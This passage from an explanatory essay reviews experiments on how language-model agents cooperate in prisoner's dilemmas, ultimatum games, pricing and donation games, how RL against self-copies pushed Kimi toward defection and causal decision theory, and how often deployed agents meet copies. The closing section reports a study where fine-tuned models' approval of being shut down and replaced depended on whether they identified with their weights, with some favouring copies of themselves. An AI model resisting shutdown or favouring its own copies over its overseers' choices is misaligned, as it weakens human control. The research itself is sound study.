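| **People in Tilburg** | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| **GPT-4o** | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| **GPT-4o, instructed to be rational** | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| **GPT-4o, instructed to be moral** | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| **o3-mini** | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| **o4-mini** | 2% | 1% | 0% |

GPT-4o cooperated at nearly the same rate whatever the payoffs were, while the people cooperated more when it paid better. Lu and colleagues estimated its preferences with van Leeuwen and Alger's method and found that, despite its seemingly moral behaviour, its weight on Kantian morality (κ) was only 0.05, half the estimate for people. In the estimated model, GPT-4o's cooperation comes mostly from a very strong dislike of being ahead (0.61, against 0.24 for people). Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o follows a rule of cooperating when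 possible. Consistent with this, it repaid cooperation 98% of the time but expected others to do so only 67% of the time.

The o3-mini and o4-mini models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, behaved almost exactly like homo oeconomicus. They nearly always defected, expected others to defect, and accepted every offer in the ultimatum games. Long and Teplica describe a similar contrast in a 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which reasoning models often defected in a public goods game while other models mostly cooperated. These models had the same kind of instructions and the same payoffs, so the difference comes from how their developers built and trained them.

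The two instructed versions in the table test whether describing the preference is enough to induce it. The moral instruction described an agent that balances self-interest against Kantian morality. It hardly changed GPT-4o's play in the prisoner's dilemmas, where the model already cooperated, but it made the model behave less like homo moralis in the ultimatum games. In these games, a proposer can split 100 points equally or unequally, and a responder who refuses the unequal split leaves both players with 10. GPT-4o accepted a split of 80 to 20 in 96% of sessions without the instruction and in 4% with it.

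A homo moralis accepts, because 20 is better for it than 10, and because the players average 50 instead of 10 if both would accept. GPT-4o apparently took "moral" to mean "fair", which is a common meaning of the word, but a preference for fairness is different from the preference of a homo moralis.

### Training a preference into a model

Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, continuing its training on small specialised sets of examples, to produce a "rational" and a "moral" version. For the rational version, they generated 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with random payoffs and calculated the best plan for a homo oeconomicus in each, assuming that others would cooperate as often as the people in Tilburg had. Each example spelled out the calculation step by step and ended with the choice. For the moral version, they made another 400 examples for a homo moralis with κ = 1/2. For 80%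 of each set, they used only games where altruism or a dislike of inequality would have led to a different plan.

In the terms of the evolutionary models, each version is a type, but the researchers chose it themselves and no payoff selected it. They estimated the preferences of both versions from their choices in the 18 games:

| | κ in the training examples | Estimated κ | Estimated dislike of being ahead |
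|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | – | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| **Rational version** | 0 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| **Moral version** | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The moral version's κ moved most of the way to its target. The rational version's κ moved away from zero, and both versions' choices still showed an aversion to being ahead that their training examples didn't contain.

The moral version responded to payoffs. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, two players who repay cooperation get 45 each. Two players who exploit cooperation when they move second average 50 each, because they get 90 when moving second and 10 when moving first, so even a full Kantian would exploit in this game. The moral version repaid cooperation in 32% of sessions in this game and in all sessions in the other five.

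But it was too cooperative in the next game, where mutual cooperation is worth 55 points instead of 45. It forecast that 90% of first movers would cooperate. With that forecast, a homo moralis would return cooperation only if κ were at least 0.76, so one with κ = 1/2 would exploit first movers who cooperated. The rational version's mistake was to always cooperate as first mover, although in the first of these games its own forecasts implied about 28 points from cooperating and 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues think the filtering may be responsible, because it left many examples in which cooperating first was the best choice.

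The trained-in preferences carried over poorly to the ultimatum games. When the split was 85 to 15, the rational version never accepted the 15 and the moral version accepted it in 2% of sessions. Both a homo oeconomicus and a homo moralis would accept it, because refusing leaves them with 10. The original GPT-4o accepted in 54% of sessions, so the training made both versions worse at following the preferences it was supposed to give them.

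### Self-driving cars

Lu and colleagues also tested the two versions on questions about self-driving cars. In one, a car must either swerve, killing its two passengers, or stay on course, killing 20 pedestrians. The passengers are the respondent and either a family member or a coworker. Respondents rate from 0 to 100 how likely they are to buy a car that saves as many lives as possible, and a car that always protects its passengers. The figures for people come from an earlier study by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues.

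| | Life-saving car, with family | Life-saving car, with coworker | Protective car, with family | Protective car, with coworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 27 | 37 | 46 | 41 |
| **GPT-4o** | 66 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
| **Rational version** | 20 | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| **Moral version** | 66 | 67 | 7 | 2 |

People approve of cars that save the most lives but prefer to buy ones that protect their passengers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the rational version adapts to personal stakes while the moral version applies one rule to everybody. The conclusion about the rational version is hard to accept, because a self-interested passenger wants the protective car, and the rational version gave that car the lowest ratings of all. Its average rating of 20 for that car is also misleading, because the spread of the ratings matches 40 answers of 100 and 160 answers of 0.

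The moral version's ratings for the life-saving car are nearly the same as GPT-4o's, so the training may have had little effect on them. The utility function used to generate the training examples also can't predict these ratings unless someone assigns payoffs to the deaths. Both versions may be relying on what GPT-4o had already learned about answering ethical questions.

### Pricing below the competitive level

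The pricing experiment does specify payoffs. Two sellers with a production cost of 1 per unit set prices simultaneously in each of 300 rounds, and customers mostly buy from the cheaper one. If each seller maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge 1.473, the Nash price, and earn about 22 each. If they maximise their joint profit, both charge 1.925 and earn about 34 each.

The experimenters gave the agents one of two prompts. One stressed long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting the rival brings in more sales. These are the average prices over the last 20 rounds, when each agent played another of the same kind:

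| | Long-run profit prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| **Rational version** | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| **Moral version** | 1.639 | 1.436 |

The moral version charged the least under both prompts, and under the competitive prompt it charged less than the Nash price. A homo moralis should do the opposite. The equilibrium condition for homo moralis, π₁ + κπ₂ = 0, gives the following price in this market, where s is the share of all potential customers that each seller serves:

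price = 1 + 1 / (4 × [1 − (1 + κ)s])

This price is the Nash price when κ = 0 and the joint-profit price when κ = 1. It is about 1.71 at κ = 1/2, the value used in the training examples, and about 1.66 at the estimated κ of 0.41. The moral version's price of 1.639 under the first prompt is close to 1.66. To charge 1.436, it would need a κ of about −0.10, which would make it slightly spiteful towards the other seller.

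Lu and colleagues explain the low price in one sentence, as consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that could be universalised. However, sellers who universalised their choice would charge the price that maximises their joint profit. If both charge 1.436, each earns about 21, which is less than at the Nash price. Low prices would fit a Kantian who also considered the customers, but homo moralis doesn't consider them.

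The competitive prompt is a more likely cause. The moral version's price fell by 0.20 when the prompt changed, although the preference the researchers tried to instil doesn't depend on wording. This drop was smaller than the rational version's 0.25 or GPT-4o's 0.31, but it took the price from roughly the level a homo moralis would set to below the Nash price.

The result is also fragile. Each average comes from three runs, and the moral version rarely changed its price after settling, so the last 20 rounds of a run add little independent evidence. When the moral version played the rational one under the competitive prompt, it charged 1.490, slightly above the Nash price.

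## Experiments that select AI agents by payoff

Unlike those games, reinforcement learning selects among a model's dispositions, because it makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 this way on games against copies of itself. It learned to defect, and it also came to favour causal decision theory when asked about decision theory in general.

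### Grading a model against its own samples

Some of the researchers' 32 versions of the dilemma were stories about rival vendors or racing drivers. Others hid the choice inside a harmless task, such as writing a haiku, where a checker tested only whether it mentioned a river. None of the versions contained words such as "prisoner" or "defect", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

Half of the versions used the payoffs of the donation game. In the other half, a lone defector got 10 points instead of 2.

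At each training step, Kimi answered every version 16 times. The researchers calculated how many points each answer would earn on average against the other 15, without running games between them, and subtracted the group's average score. A positive result made that answer and its reasoning more likely in future, and a negative one made them less likely.

Suppose 8 of 16 samples cooperate in the donation game. Each cooperator faces 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and earns −0.07 on average, while each defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and earns 1.07. The group's average is 0.50, so training makes the cooperators' reasoning less likely and the defectors' more likely, with the same weight of 0.57. If all 16 make the same choice, every sample's score equals the average and the group provides no training signal.

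Training took 70 steps, or about 36,000 samples. A commenter on the note put the average score at 0.95 points before training and 0.001 afterwards. With either set of payoffs, a group's average score is at least as high as its share of cooperators, so cooperation had practically vanished by the end of training.

The researchers published Kimi's reasoning about the two vendors at the fair at three stages. At step 35 it still held its price because it expected its copy to do whatever it did. At step 70 it noted again that the other vendor was the same model, but now inferred from this that both would see that cutting the price dominates. It decided that its choice couldn't influence the other vendor's, and cut the price.

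### From one game to general opinions

The researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times, before and after training, which decision theory is correct. The trained model named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as it had before. On the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way. The net shift of 22 answers is about 32% of those that had agreed only with evidential decision theory before training.

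The researchers counted one answer per question, and Kimi doesn't always answer the same way, so some of these changes would have happened without any training. But chance would move answers in both directions about equally often, so it would produce a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 2 towards the causal theory only about five times in a million.

Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, as in Newcomb's problem, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games in which cooperating pays only if the partner cooperates too), and 3 were abstract. Kimi had therefore learned something broader than a habit of defecting in one game. It still answered just under 90% of DTBench's capability questions correctly, so it could still identify what the theories recommend.

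The new opinion was not very stable, though, because it depended on what else the question mentioned:

| Question | Answer counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Given that LessWrong users prefer one box, which theory do you agree with more? | Causal | 118 of 997 | 253 of 998 |
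| Are LessWrong users systematically overconfident? | Yes | 80 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

Most LessWrong users think one should cooperate with a copy of oneself, so the first two questions are nearly the same. When the forum was mentioned, the trained Kimi's reasoning moved to the users' view that cooperation is rational.

### Why identical copies did not help

Kimi's opponents were as similar to it as an opponent can be, yet the grading registered no positive assortment. If k of the 16 samples cooperate, the other 15 contain k − 1 cooperators from a cooperator's point of view and k from a defector's. The difference in their chances of facing a cooperator is

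(k − 1)/15 − k/15 = −1/15,

whatever k is, as long as the group contains both. The figure is slightly negative because a sample never plays itself. In the donation game, cooperating pays only if assortment is above 1/2. With −1/15, a cooperator's disadvantage is 1 + 2/15, or about 1.13, which is the gap between −0.07 and 1.07 in the example.

Training acts on differences between samples. All samples come from the same weights and differ in the line of reasoning they happened to follow, so this reasoning is the trait that spreads or disappears. In the terms of the evolutionary models, a sample that reasons its way to cooperation and one that reasons its way to defection are two types, although the same model produced both. The two types draw their opponents from practically the same pool. Samples were also graded only against others in their group, so competition was entirely local, and a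 group full of cooperators gained nothing from its high average.

Other ways of choosing opponents would not have changed the direction of selection. If the researchers had scored each sample against a separate group, cooperators and defectors would have faced the same opponents, so assortment would have been zero and the cooperators' disadvantage exactly 1. In groups of two, a cooperator paired with a defector can face only that defector, so assortment is −1.

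Actually pairing off the samples gives a noisier result, so the researchers avoided this method. In a group of two cooperators and two defectors, the cooperators meet each other in one of the three possible pairings. They then earn 1 each while the defectors earn 0, and training favours cooperation. In the other two pairings, the cooperators earn −1 each and the defectors 2. Assortative matching would regularly produce the pairing that favours cooperation. If a sample faced another sample that had made the same choice with probability σ, and otherwise a random member of the group, training would favour cooperation in the donation game once σ was above about 1/2.

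### How much a copy learns from its own choice

An evidential reasoner in Kimi's place may still have a reason to cooperate, and the researchers worked out when. Let p again be the probability of cooperating that both copies share. Unless a copy already knows p, finding itself cooperating is evidence that p is high, and therefore that its twin is likely to cooperate. How strong the evidence is depends on how uncertain it was about p beforehand. Let m be its average estimate of p. Then

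r = (variance of its estimate of p) / (m × (1 − m)),

where r is again the difference between the twin's chance of cooperating if the copy cooperates and if it defects. In the donation game an evidential reasoner cooperates if r is above 1/2. These are the results for four beliefs that all have an average of 50%:

| What the copy believes about p | r | Choice in the donation game |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 50% | 0 | defects |
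| Every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 1/3 | defects |
| Values near 0% and 100% are likelier than those in between (the "Jeffreys prior") | 1/2 | indifferent |
| It is either 0% or 100% | 1 | cooperates |

So playing against a copy is not enough to make an evidential reasoner cooperate. In the versions where a lone defector gets 10 points, r would have to be much higher, above 5/6 with an average estimate of 50%.

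In those versions, if both copies cooperate with probability p, each earns 9p − 8p² on average, which is highest at p = 9/16. A reasoner who chose one policy for both copies would therefore cooperate only 56% of the time and earn 2.53 on average, compared with 1 for always cooperating. So in half of the training games, non-causal theories also recommend defecting some of the time, provided the model can randomise.

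In the table, r ranges from 0 to 1, depending on what a copy knows about itself, but the effective assortment in training was −1/15 throughout. Even when a copy had good evidence that its twin would match its choice, its line of reasoning scored below average and became rarer.

### Where reinforcement learning can settle

The drift towards defection fits a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies environments in which the reward can depend directly on the learner's policy (its probabilities of choosing each action) as well as on the action it takes. A predictor who knows the policy creates such an environment, and so does a copy that follows the same policy.

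Their learners are value-based, meaning that they estimate how much reward each action brings and use these estimates to decide what to do. Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, which is one where every action the policy chooses is optimal given that the learner has that policy.

Always cooperating is not ratifiable in a twin prisoner's dilemma with donation-game payoffs, where a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other player gets 2. Suppose a learner cooperates 95% of the time and defects the other 5% to explore. Its copy independently does the same, so the learner finds that cooperating brings 0.9 on average and defecting brings 1.9. It starts to defect more often, and so does its copy. Once both defect 95% of the time, defecting brings 0.1 and cooperating brings −0.9, so the learner has no reason to change back, although its average reward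 has fallen from 0.95 to 0.05.

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows the learner's policy but not what it will do on a particular occasion. A learner that takes only the closed box 99% of the time finds $1 million in it 99% of the time. Taking one box earns $990,000 on average, and taking both earns $991,000. The learner therefore shifts towards taking both, and the predictor stops filling the box.

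Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists, but that some learners normally cannot reach it and so never settle on a policy. For example, suppose a predictor locks one of two doors, and locks each door as often as the learner picks it. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each door half the time. A learner that takes the door with the better record, apart from occasional trials of the other, keeps finding the door it picks most locked, so it switches back and forth.

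The researchers trained Kimi with a method that adjusts the probability of whole samples directly, without estimating a value for each action, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. One commenter used a version of Newcomb's problem to show why the result should carry over. The reward is 10p − x, where p is the probability that the model takes one box, and x is 1 if it does so this time and 0 otherwise. All samples in a group come from the same weights, so p is the same for all of them, and samples that take one box always score 1 less than the others.

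Another commenter claimed that PPO, a widely used training method, produces evidential reasoners. The argument that followed was mainly about the tickle defence. Comparing samples with the same p is like comparing smokers who have the same craving, so an act gives the grader no further information about the copy. The agents are expected to defect whether or not they are called evidential reasoners.

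*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* concerns only behaviour. In 2024, Oesterheld and other researchers asked whether a language model trained in a Newcomblike environment would also favour causal decision theory on abstract questions. The Kimi experiment is initial evidence that this can happen.

### Doubts about the Kimi result

The researchers designed the experiment to show the effect with as few resources as possible, and they think it very unlikely that developers train their products on games that so closely mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma. In more ordinary multi-agent training, the push towards causal reasoning may be much weaker and noisier, though there may also be far more such training. Other training might easily override the change in opinion. The researchers trained one model and have no good estimate of how large the effect would be elsewhere. An earlier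 run, in which they kept altering the games, gave broadly similar results.

Some commenters objected that a training method that lowers the average score from 0.95 to 0.001 is broken. Others replied that such methods are meant to improve a model's score against a fixed opponent, and this one did. Against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, a defector earns 1.8 and a cooperator 0.8. Both sides are right about the comparison they make. The theory predicts the fall in the average score, but a company whose copies of the model deal with each other would still be worse off.

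Two commenters sympathetic to functional decision theory thought it probably recommends defection here too. The grading gives some support to this. According to the texts, mutual cooperation was worth 1 point each, but training used only the difference from the group's average, which is zero whether all 16 samples cooperate or all 16 defect. One commenter suggested repeating the experiment with the grading rule explained in the text, which would show whether Kimi defects because it has inferred the real incentives or because it has come to favor causal arguments.

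The meaning of a stated preference is also unclear. One commenter argued that models name functional decision theory because they expect people who ask about it to like it. On that view, training may have changed which answer Kimi thinks the question calls for. Another pointed out that texts about decision theory associate defecting in prisoner's dilemmas with the causal theory, so a model trained to defect could start naming that theory without reasoning differently elsewhere. The step 70 sample and the spread of the 24 questions suggest that the reasoning did change, but neither rules out such effects.

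So far, stronger models have favoured causal decision theory less than weaker ones have, whereas one would expect the opposite if ordinary training pushed hard in its favour. A researcher who helped develop DTBench took this as evidence that AI companies are not yet doing much training that would push models towards it.

### Rewards that favour cooperation

If the problem is the assortment that grading captures, changing what is graded should change the outcome. The simplest change is to give both players the sum of their scores. In the donation game, cooperating lowers the agent's own score by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so it raises the sum by 1, and training then favours cooperation at every p. In the versions with the payoff of 10, the sums are 2 for mutual cooperation, 9 if only one player cooperates and 0 for mutual defection. Cooperating then raises the expected sum only if the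 partner cooperates less than 9/16 of the time, so training would settle on cooperating with probability 9/16, which is the best policy for two copies.

One commenter assumed AI companies already reward teams this way when they train agents to work together. But a shared reward doesn't specifically favour evidential reasoning, because an agent that wants the team's total to be high has ordinary causal reasons to cooperate, even with a partner nothing like itself. Commenters disagreed about the side effects of rewarding cooperation. One thought it would also push a model's opinions towards functional or evidential decision theory, because these are the main theories it knows that recommend cooperating with a copy. Another thought the model could instead learn to choose based on what its developer would want, which fits a causal theory just as well.

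Selection also depends on who gives the score. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) analyses agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on expected utility, the result depends on both the decision theory the agent uses to get a high score and the one the overseer uses to calculate it. Suppose an overseer sees only one copy's choice in the donation game and estimates the payoff. If it reasons evidentially and expects the copies to match, it gives about 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so training favours cooperation. If it reasons causally, it holds the other copy's behaviour fixed and always scores defection 1 higher than cooperation.

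The researchers also suggest instructing the model to work out which policy it would want every instance in its situation to follow, and then follow it. In the donation game it would always cooperate, so training would have no defecting samples to reinforce. This works only if the model never defects. If one sample in a thousand defected by mistake, a defector would appear among the 512 samples about every second step, earn 2 points against 15 cooperators, and be reinforced.

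Someone could also try to defeat this defence by raising the payoff for lone defection to 4. The best shared policy is then to cooperate 75% of the time, which a model can follow only if it can randomise reliably. The researchers expect that training would make a model that can't do this increasingly miscalibrated, or biased in its reasoning, until it always defected. They suggest giving the model a random number generator, because they consider it dangerous to teach a model to randomise internally.

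Such instructions direct the model to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds this approach into the learner, partly in response to Bell and colleagues. Its agents plan for the worst case among the possibilities they consider, and they can represent environments that depend on their own policy. The implementation covers small problems with a finite number of outcomes, which are far simpler than the problems a language model deals with.

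### Selecting whole models

Training on samples compares different outputs of one model. Selection can also compare different models, and then the similarity between copies of a model affects which models spread. A commenter imagined several models, such as Kimi, Qwen and Gemma, that each play only copies of themselves, and the highest scorers become more common. If one model cooperates 90% of the time in the donation game and another 10%, they earn 0.9 and 0.1. The cooperative model spreads because assortment between the models is complete.

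The commenter left open whether this effect would be stronger than the pressure within each model. Seventy training steps were enough to stop Kimi from cooperating, so selection among finished models may come too late. Developers could also make the same comparison during training, saving versions of a model and keeping the one whose copies do best together. With the figures above, they would keep the untrained Kimi, which averaged 0.95, over the trained one, which averaged 0.001.

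Evolution strategies do something similar at every step. The method, which OpenAI described in 2017 as a way to train neural networks on many computers at once, makes small random changes to a model's weights, measures how well each altered version does, and moves the weights towards the successful ones. In the donation game, a version that cooperates with probability p against a partner that cooperates with probability q earns 2q − p. Suppose the original model cooperates half the time, and that one altered version does so 60% of the time and another 40%:

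| Opponent | Version that cooperates 60% | Version that cooperates 40% | Training moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy with the same change | 0.6 | 0.4 | cooperation |
| The original model | 0.4 | 0.6 | defection |
| Each of these half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |

The three rows correspond to σ = 1, σ = 0 and σ = 1/2, and the results match the theory's threshold. All the opponents are almost identical to the version being tested, and the outcome depends on whether both players have the new change.

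Random changes to the weights are therefore not enough on their own. A commenter concluded that if they were added to the method used on Kimi, the model would probably still learn to defect against its twin, because nothing would pair each altered version with its own copy.

Evolution strategies might select for something other than evidential reasoning. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker puzzle, a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once he is there. Once in town, an evidential reasoner knows he has been rescued, so paying is no longer evidence of anything he wants. He doesn't pay, and a good predictor would therefore have left him in the desert. A functional reasoner would pay. A commenter noted that developers can run this test on a model, because they can estimate from its weights how likely it is to pay. Versions that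 pay get rescued and score higher, so selection on whole versions should favour paying.

If the commenter's argument is right, complete assortment between versions favours the policy that does best when every copy follows it. An evidential reasoner may choose that policy in a twin prisoner's dilemma, but doesn't in Parfit's case.

### Populations of agents

In Kimi's training, selection acted on the weights of one model. Other experiments are closer to the evolutionary models because they create a population of agents and let those with the highest payoffs pass on a trait.

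Wang and colleagues at DeepMind selected agents by payoff before language models could play such games. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), they gave each agent an extra reward term for its own motivation and let that term evolve across the population, while the agents learned how to act through reinforcement learning. This is a computer version of the indirect evolutionary approach. Theory predicts that altruism will not evolve under random matching, so they also considered "assortative matchmaking", which chooses an agent's partners using an honest, up-to-date signal of how cooperative those partners are.

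They did not consider matchmaking a general solution, because agents in the social dilemmas researchers usually study have no honest signal to observe.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents, all running on the same language model, each write a strategy for a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The agents played twelve rounds in random pairs and never met the same partner twice. Donors could see how the recipient had treated its last partner, and how that partner had behaved before, up to three steps back. The six agents with the most resources then survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading those of the survivors. The experiment ran for ten generations.

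Five runs with each of three models gave very different results. Donations by GPT-4o agents declined over the generations in all five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three runs but not in the other two. Those three runs began with average donations of 50% or more of the donor's resources, and the other two with 44% and 47%, so the outcome may depend on small differences at the start. Donations by Gemini 1.5 Flash agents sometimes rose, but these increases later collapsed.

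If some of the twelve agents always gave and the others never did, assortment would be −1/11, for the same reason as in Kimi's groups. Agents were also compared only with the agents they had played. Unconditional generosity cannot spread under these conditions, so selection could favour generosity only if agents treated generous partners better than stingy ones. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only one step back in a partner's history, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents and not at all among the Gemini agents, which fits this explanation. They also let agents spend their own resources to reduce a partner's. This helped the Claude agents, who did it in 0.06% of encounters, and hurt the Gemini agents, who did it in 14%.

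Another possible explanation, which doesn't require selection, is that each model tends to shift strategies in a particular direction when it rewrites them. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents less so. Vallinder and Hughes raised this explanation but didn't test it.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, compared populations under selection with populations without it. Twenty agents, all Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered hard arithmetic questions for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer. In one market a wrong answer cost 500, so three in a row meant bankruptcy. In the other, agents paid 1 for every token, or word fragment,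 they produced. A bankrupt agent's replacement received a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In the populations without selection, two randomly chosen agents were replaced each round by agents with rewritten versions of others' prompts.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Market that fines errors** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
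| **Market that charges for tokens** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **No selection** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the last row, rewriting alone seems to have raised accuracy, though with ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. Without this comparison, the whole increase from 37% to 94% would have seemed due to the market. Some or all of the growth in generosity among the Claude 3.5 agents in the donation game could also have come from rewriting.

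The agents knew nothing about the payment rules and got no feedback, so they could not have been deliberately adapting to the market. Accuracy still collapsed in the market that charged only for tokens, because agents that write less also calculate less. A market could indirectly make agents more or less cooperative in the same way, if cooperativeness is correlated with something the market rewards.

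The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, which did not involve cooperation, shows that a type can be a prompt when every agent is a copy of one model. The agents had identical weights, and selection acted on their prompts. In 8 of the 10 runs with a charge for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder. If such agents played a donation game in random pairs, an agent with a newly rewritten prompt would almost never meet another with the same prompt, however alike the agents were otherwise.

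The theory is about who meets whom, but neither of the two experiments with language models varied this. A suitable test would use the donation game, hide agents' histories so that reputation can't help, and include populations without selection. It would also pair each new prompt with a copy of itself in a fixed share of its games. Types that always cooperate should spread when that share is above one half and disappear when it is below.

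## Observation: how often deployed AI agents meet their own kind

In such a test, an experimenter would set how often a new prompt meets copies of itself. Outside the laboratory, that frequency depends on how companies build and buy agents, and companies publish only indirect evidence of it.

### Teams and fleets that run on one model

Some agents deal only with copies of themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic described nine Claude agents that worked in parallel on an AI safety problem and shared their findings through a forum where every participant was Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 cumulative hours, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

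The companies' internal fleets are much larger. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts agent use in the company's research organisation at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. More and more of its researchers run four or more agents at once, counting subagents, which an agent launches itself. But these figures don't measure how often agents exchange messages, and they would include a thousand agents that each fix a separate bug for a separate engineer and never interact.

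Agents in ordinary companies have mostly dealt with people. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in use between July and October 2025. Of these, 41% ran on one model and 59% on several, though a system with one model may contain only one agent. Only about 8% mainly served other software, and the rest served employees or customers.

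Agents have spread quickly since then. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures reports in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that agents now use 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Agents overtook human users there only in February 2026. But an agent also uses tokens when it reads files or its own notes, so it can use many without meeting another agent.

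### What market shares can and cannot show

If the agents of different companies met at random, we could calculate the chance that two of them came from the same provider from the providers' market shares. Four sources give very different shares.

Menlo, which invests in Anthropic, estimated how much companies spend on access to models, drawing on a September 2026 survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese newspaper report). Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, asked 100 executives at large companies how they expected to divide their spending in 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*). Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, counted the main platform on which 162 companies build their agents. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China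 vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) counts the US businesses that pay each provider, using payment records from the corporate card company Ramp.

| Source | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Chance that two random picks match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Spending on model access, September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 41% |
| The Decoder | Model spending expected for 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% | 35% |
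| Marshall | Main agent platform, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% | 18% |
| Econ Lab | Businesses that pay, July 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% | – | – |

The last column is the sum of the squares of the three shares. It is empty for Ramp's figures because a business can pay both providers. In each investor's survey, the company it has invested in receives more than half of the spending. Investor bias need not explain these results, because the surveys also differ in date, in the companies they cover and in whether they measure actual or expected spending.

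Even the highest of these figures is compatible with σ = 0. With Menlo's shares and random meetings, 55% of the agents that any agent meets run on Anthropic models, whether it runs on an Anthropic model or an OpenAI one. A large market share therefore creates no assortment by itself.

Two agents from the same provider could also easily run different models. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, three quarters of Anthropic's customers ran Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, while only 46% of OpenAI's customers ran its latest models at the time.

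Companies also mix providers. In the same survey, 81% used three or more model families; less than a year earlier, 68% did. Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses using Ramp, which are mostly smaller, paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share of a year before. This could mean that agents running on different providers' models interact within a single company, or only that its engineers use one model and its sales team another.

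Measuring σ would require a log of dealings between agents that recorded the version and instructions on both sides. The log would have to start while a new version was still rare, because σ describes how often newcomers meet each other. Market shares don't measure this, because they describe models that have already spread.

### How alike copies are

Two agents with identical weights can behave very differently. GPT-4o, for example, cooperated less often when Lu and colleagues instructed it to be rational. Instructions even affect how a model treats its supposed copies. In the first study by Long and Teplica, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed between 1.6 points less and 3.9 points more per round when it was shown its own name as its opponent's, depending on the two players' instructions. For Qwen3, the range was from 3.4 points less to 4.2 more.

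Versions of a model from one provider can differ enough to break software. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones because they had fitted their prompts and tools to the old model's behaviour, and upgrading would have disrupted their work. The surveys and experiments here don't measure how much the same model's behaviour changes when it has different tools.

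A little extra training can change a model's answers about its copies. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of several ideas of what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its family of models or its goal. The dialogues contained only descriptions, such as that the model ends when its weights no longer exist anywhere, and Hao and Ho removed any that expressed a preference or value judgement. They then asked each model whether an identical deployment elsewhere was itself, and whether it would approve a plan to shut it down and give its work to a substitute.

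| What the model learned that "I" refers to | Calls an identical deployment itself | Approves an identical substitute | Approves an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No extra training** | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| **Its weights** | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| **Its model family** | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| **Its goal** | 80% | 95% | 52% |

Without the extra training, the models accepted a stranger as a substitute slightly more often than a copy. After training on the idea that they were their weights, they preferred a copy by 56 percentage points. Two models can therefore share nearly all their training and still differ sharply in how much they favor their copies. These are answers to written scenarios with nothing at stake, so they don't show that such a model would give up points for a copy in a donation game.

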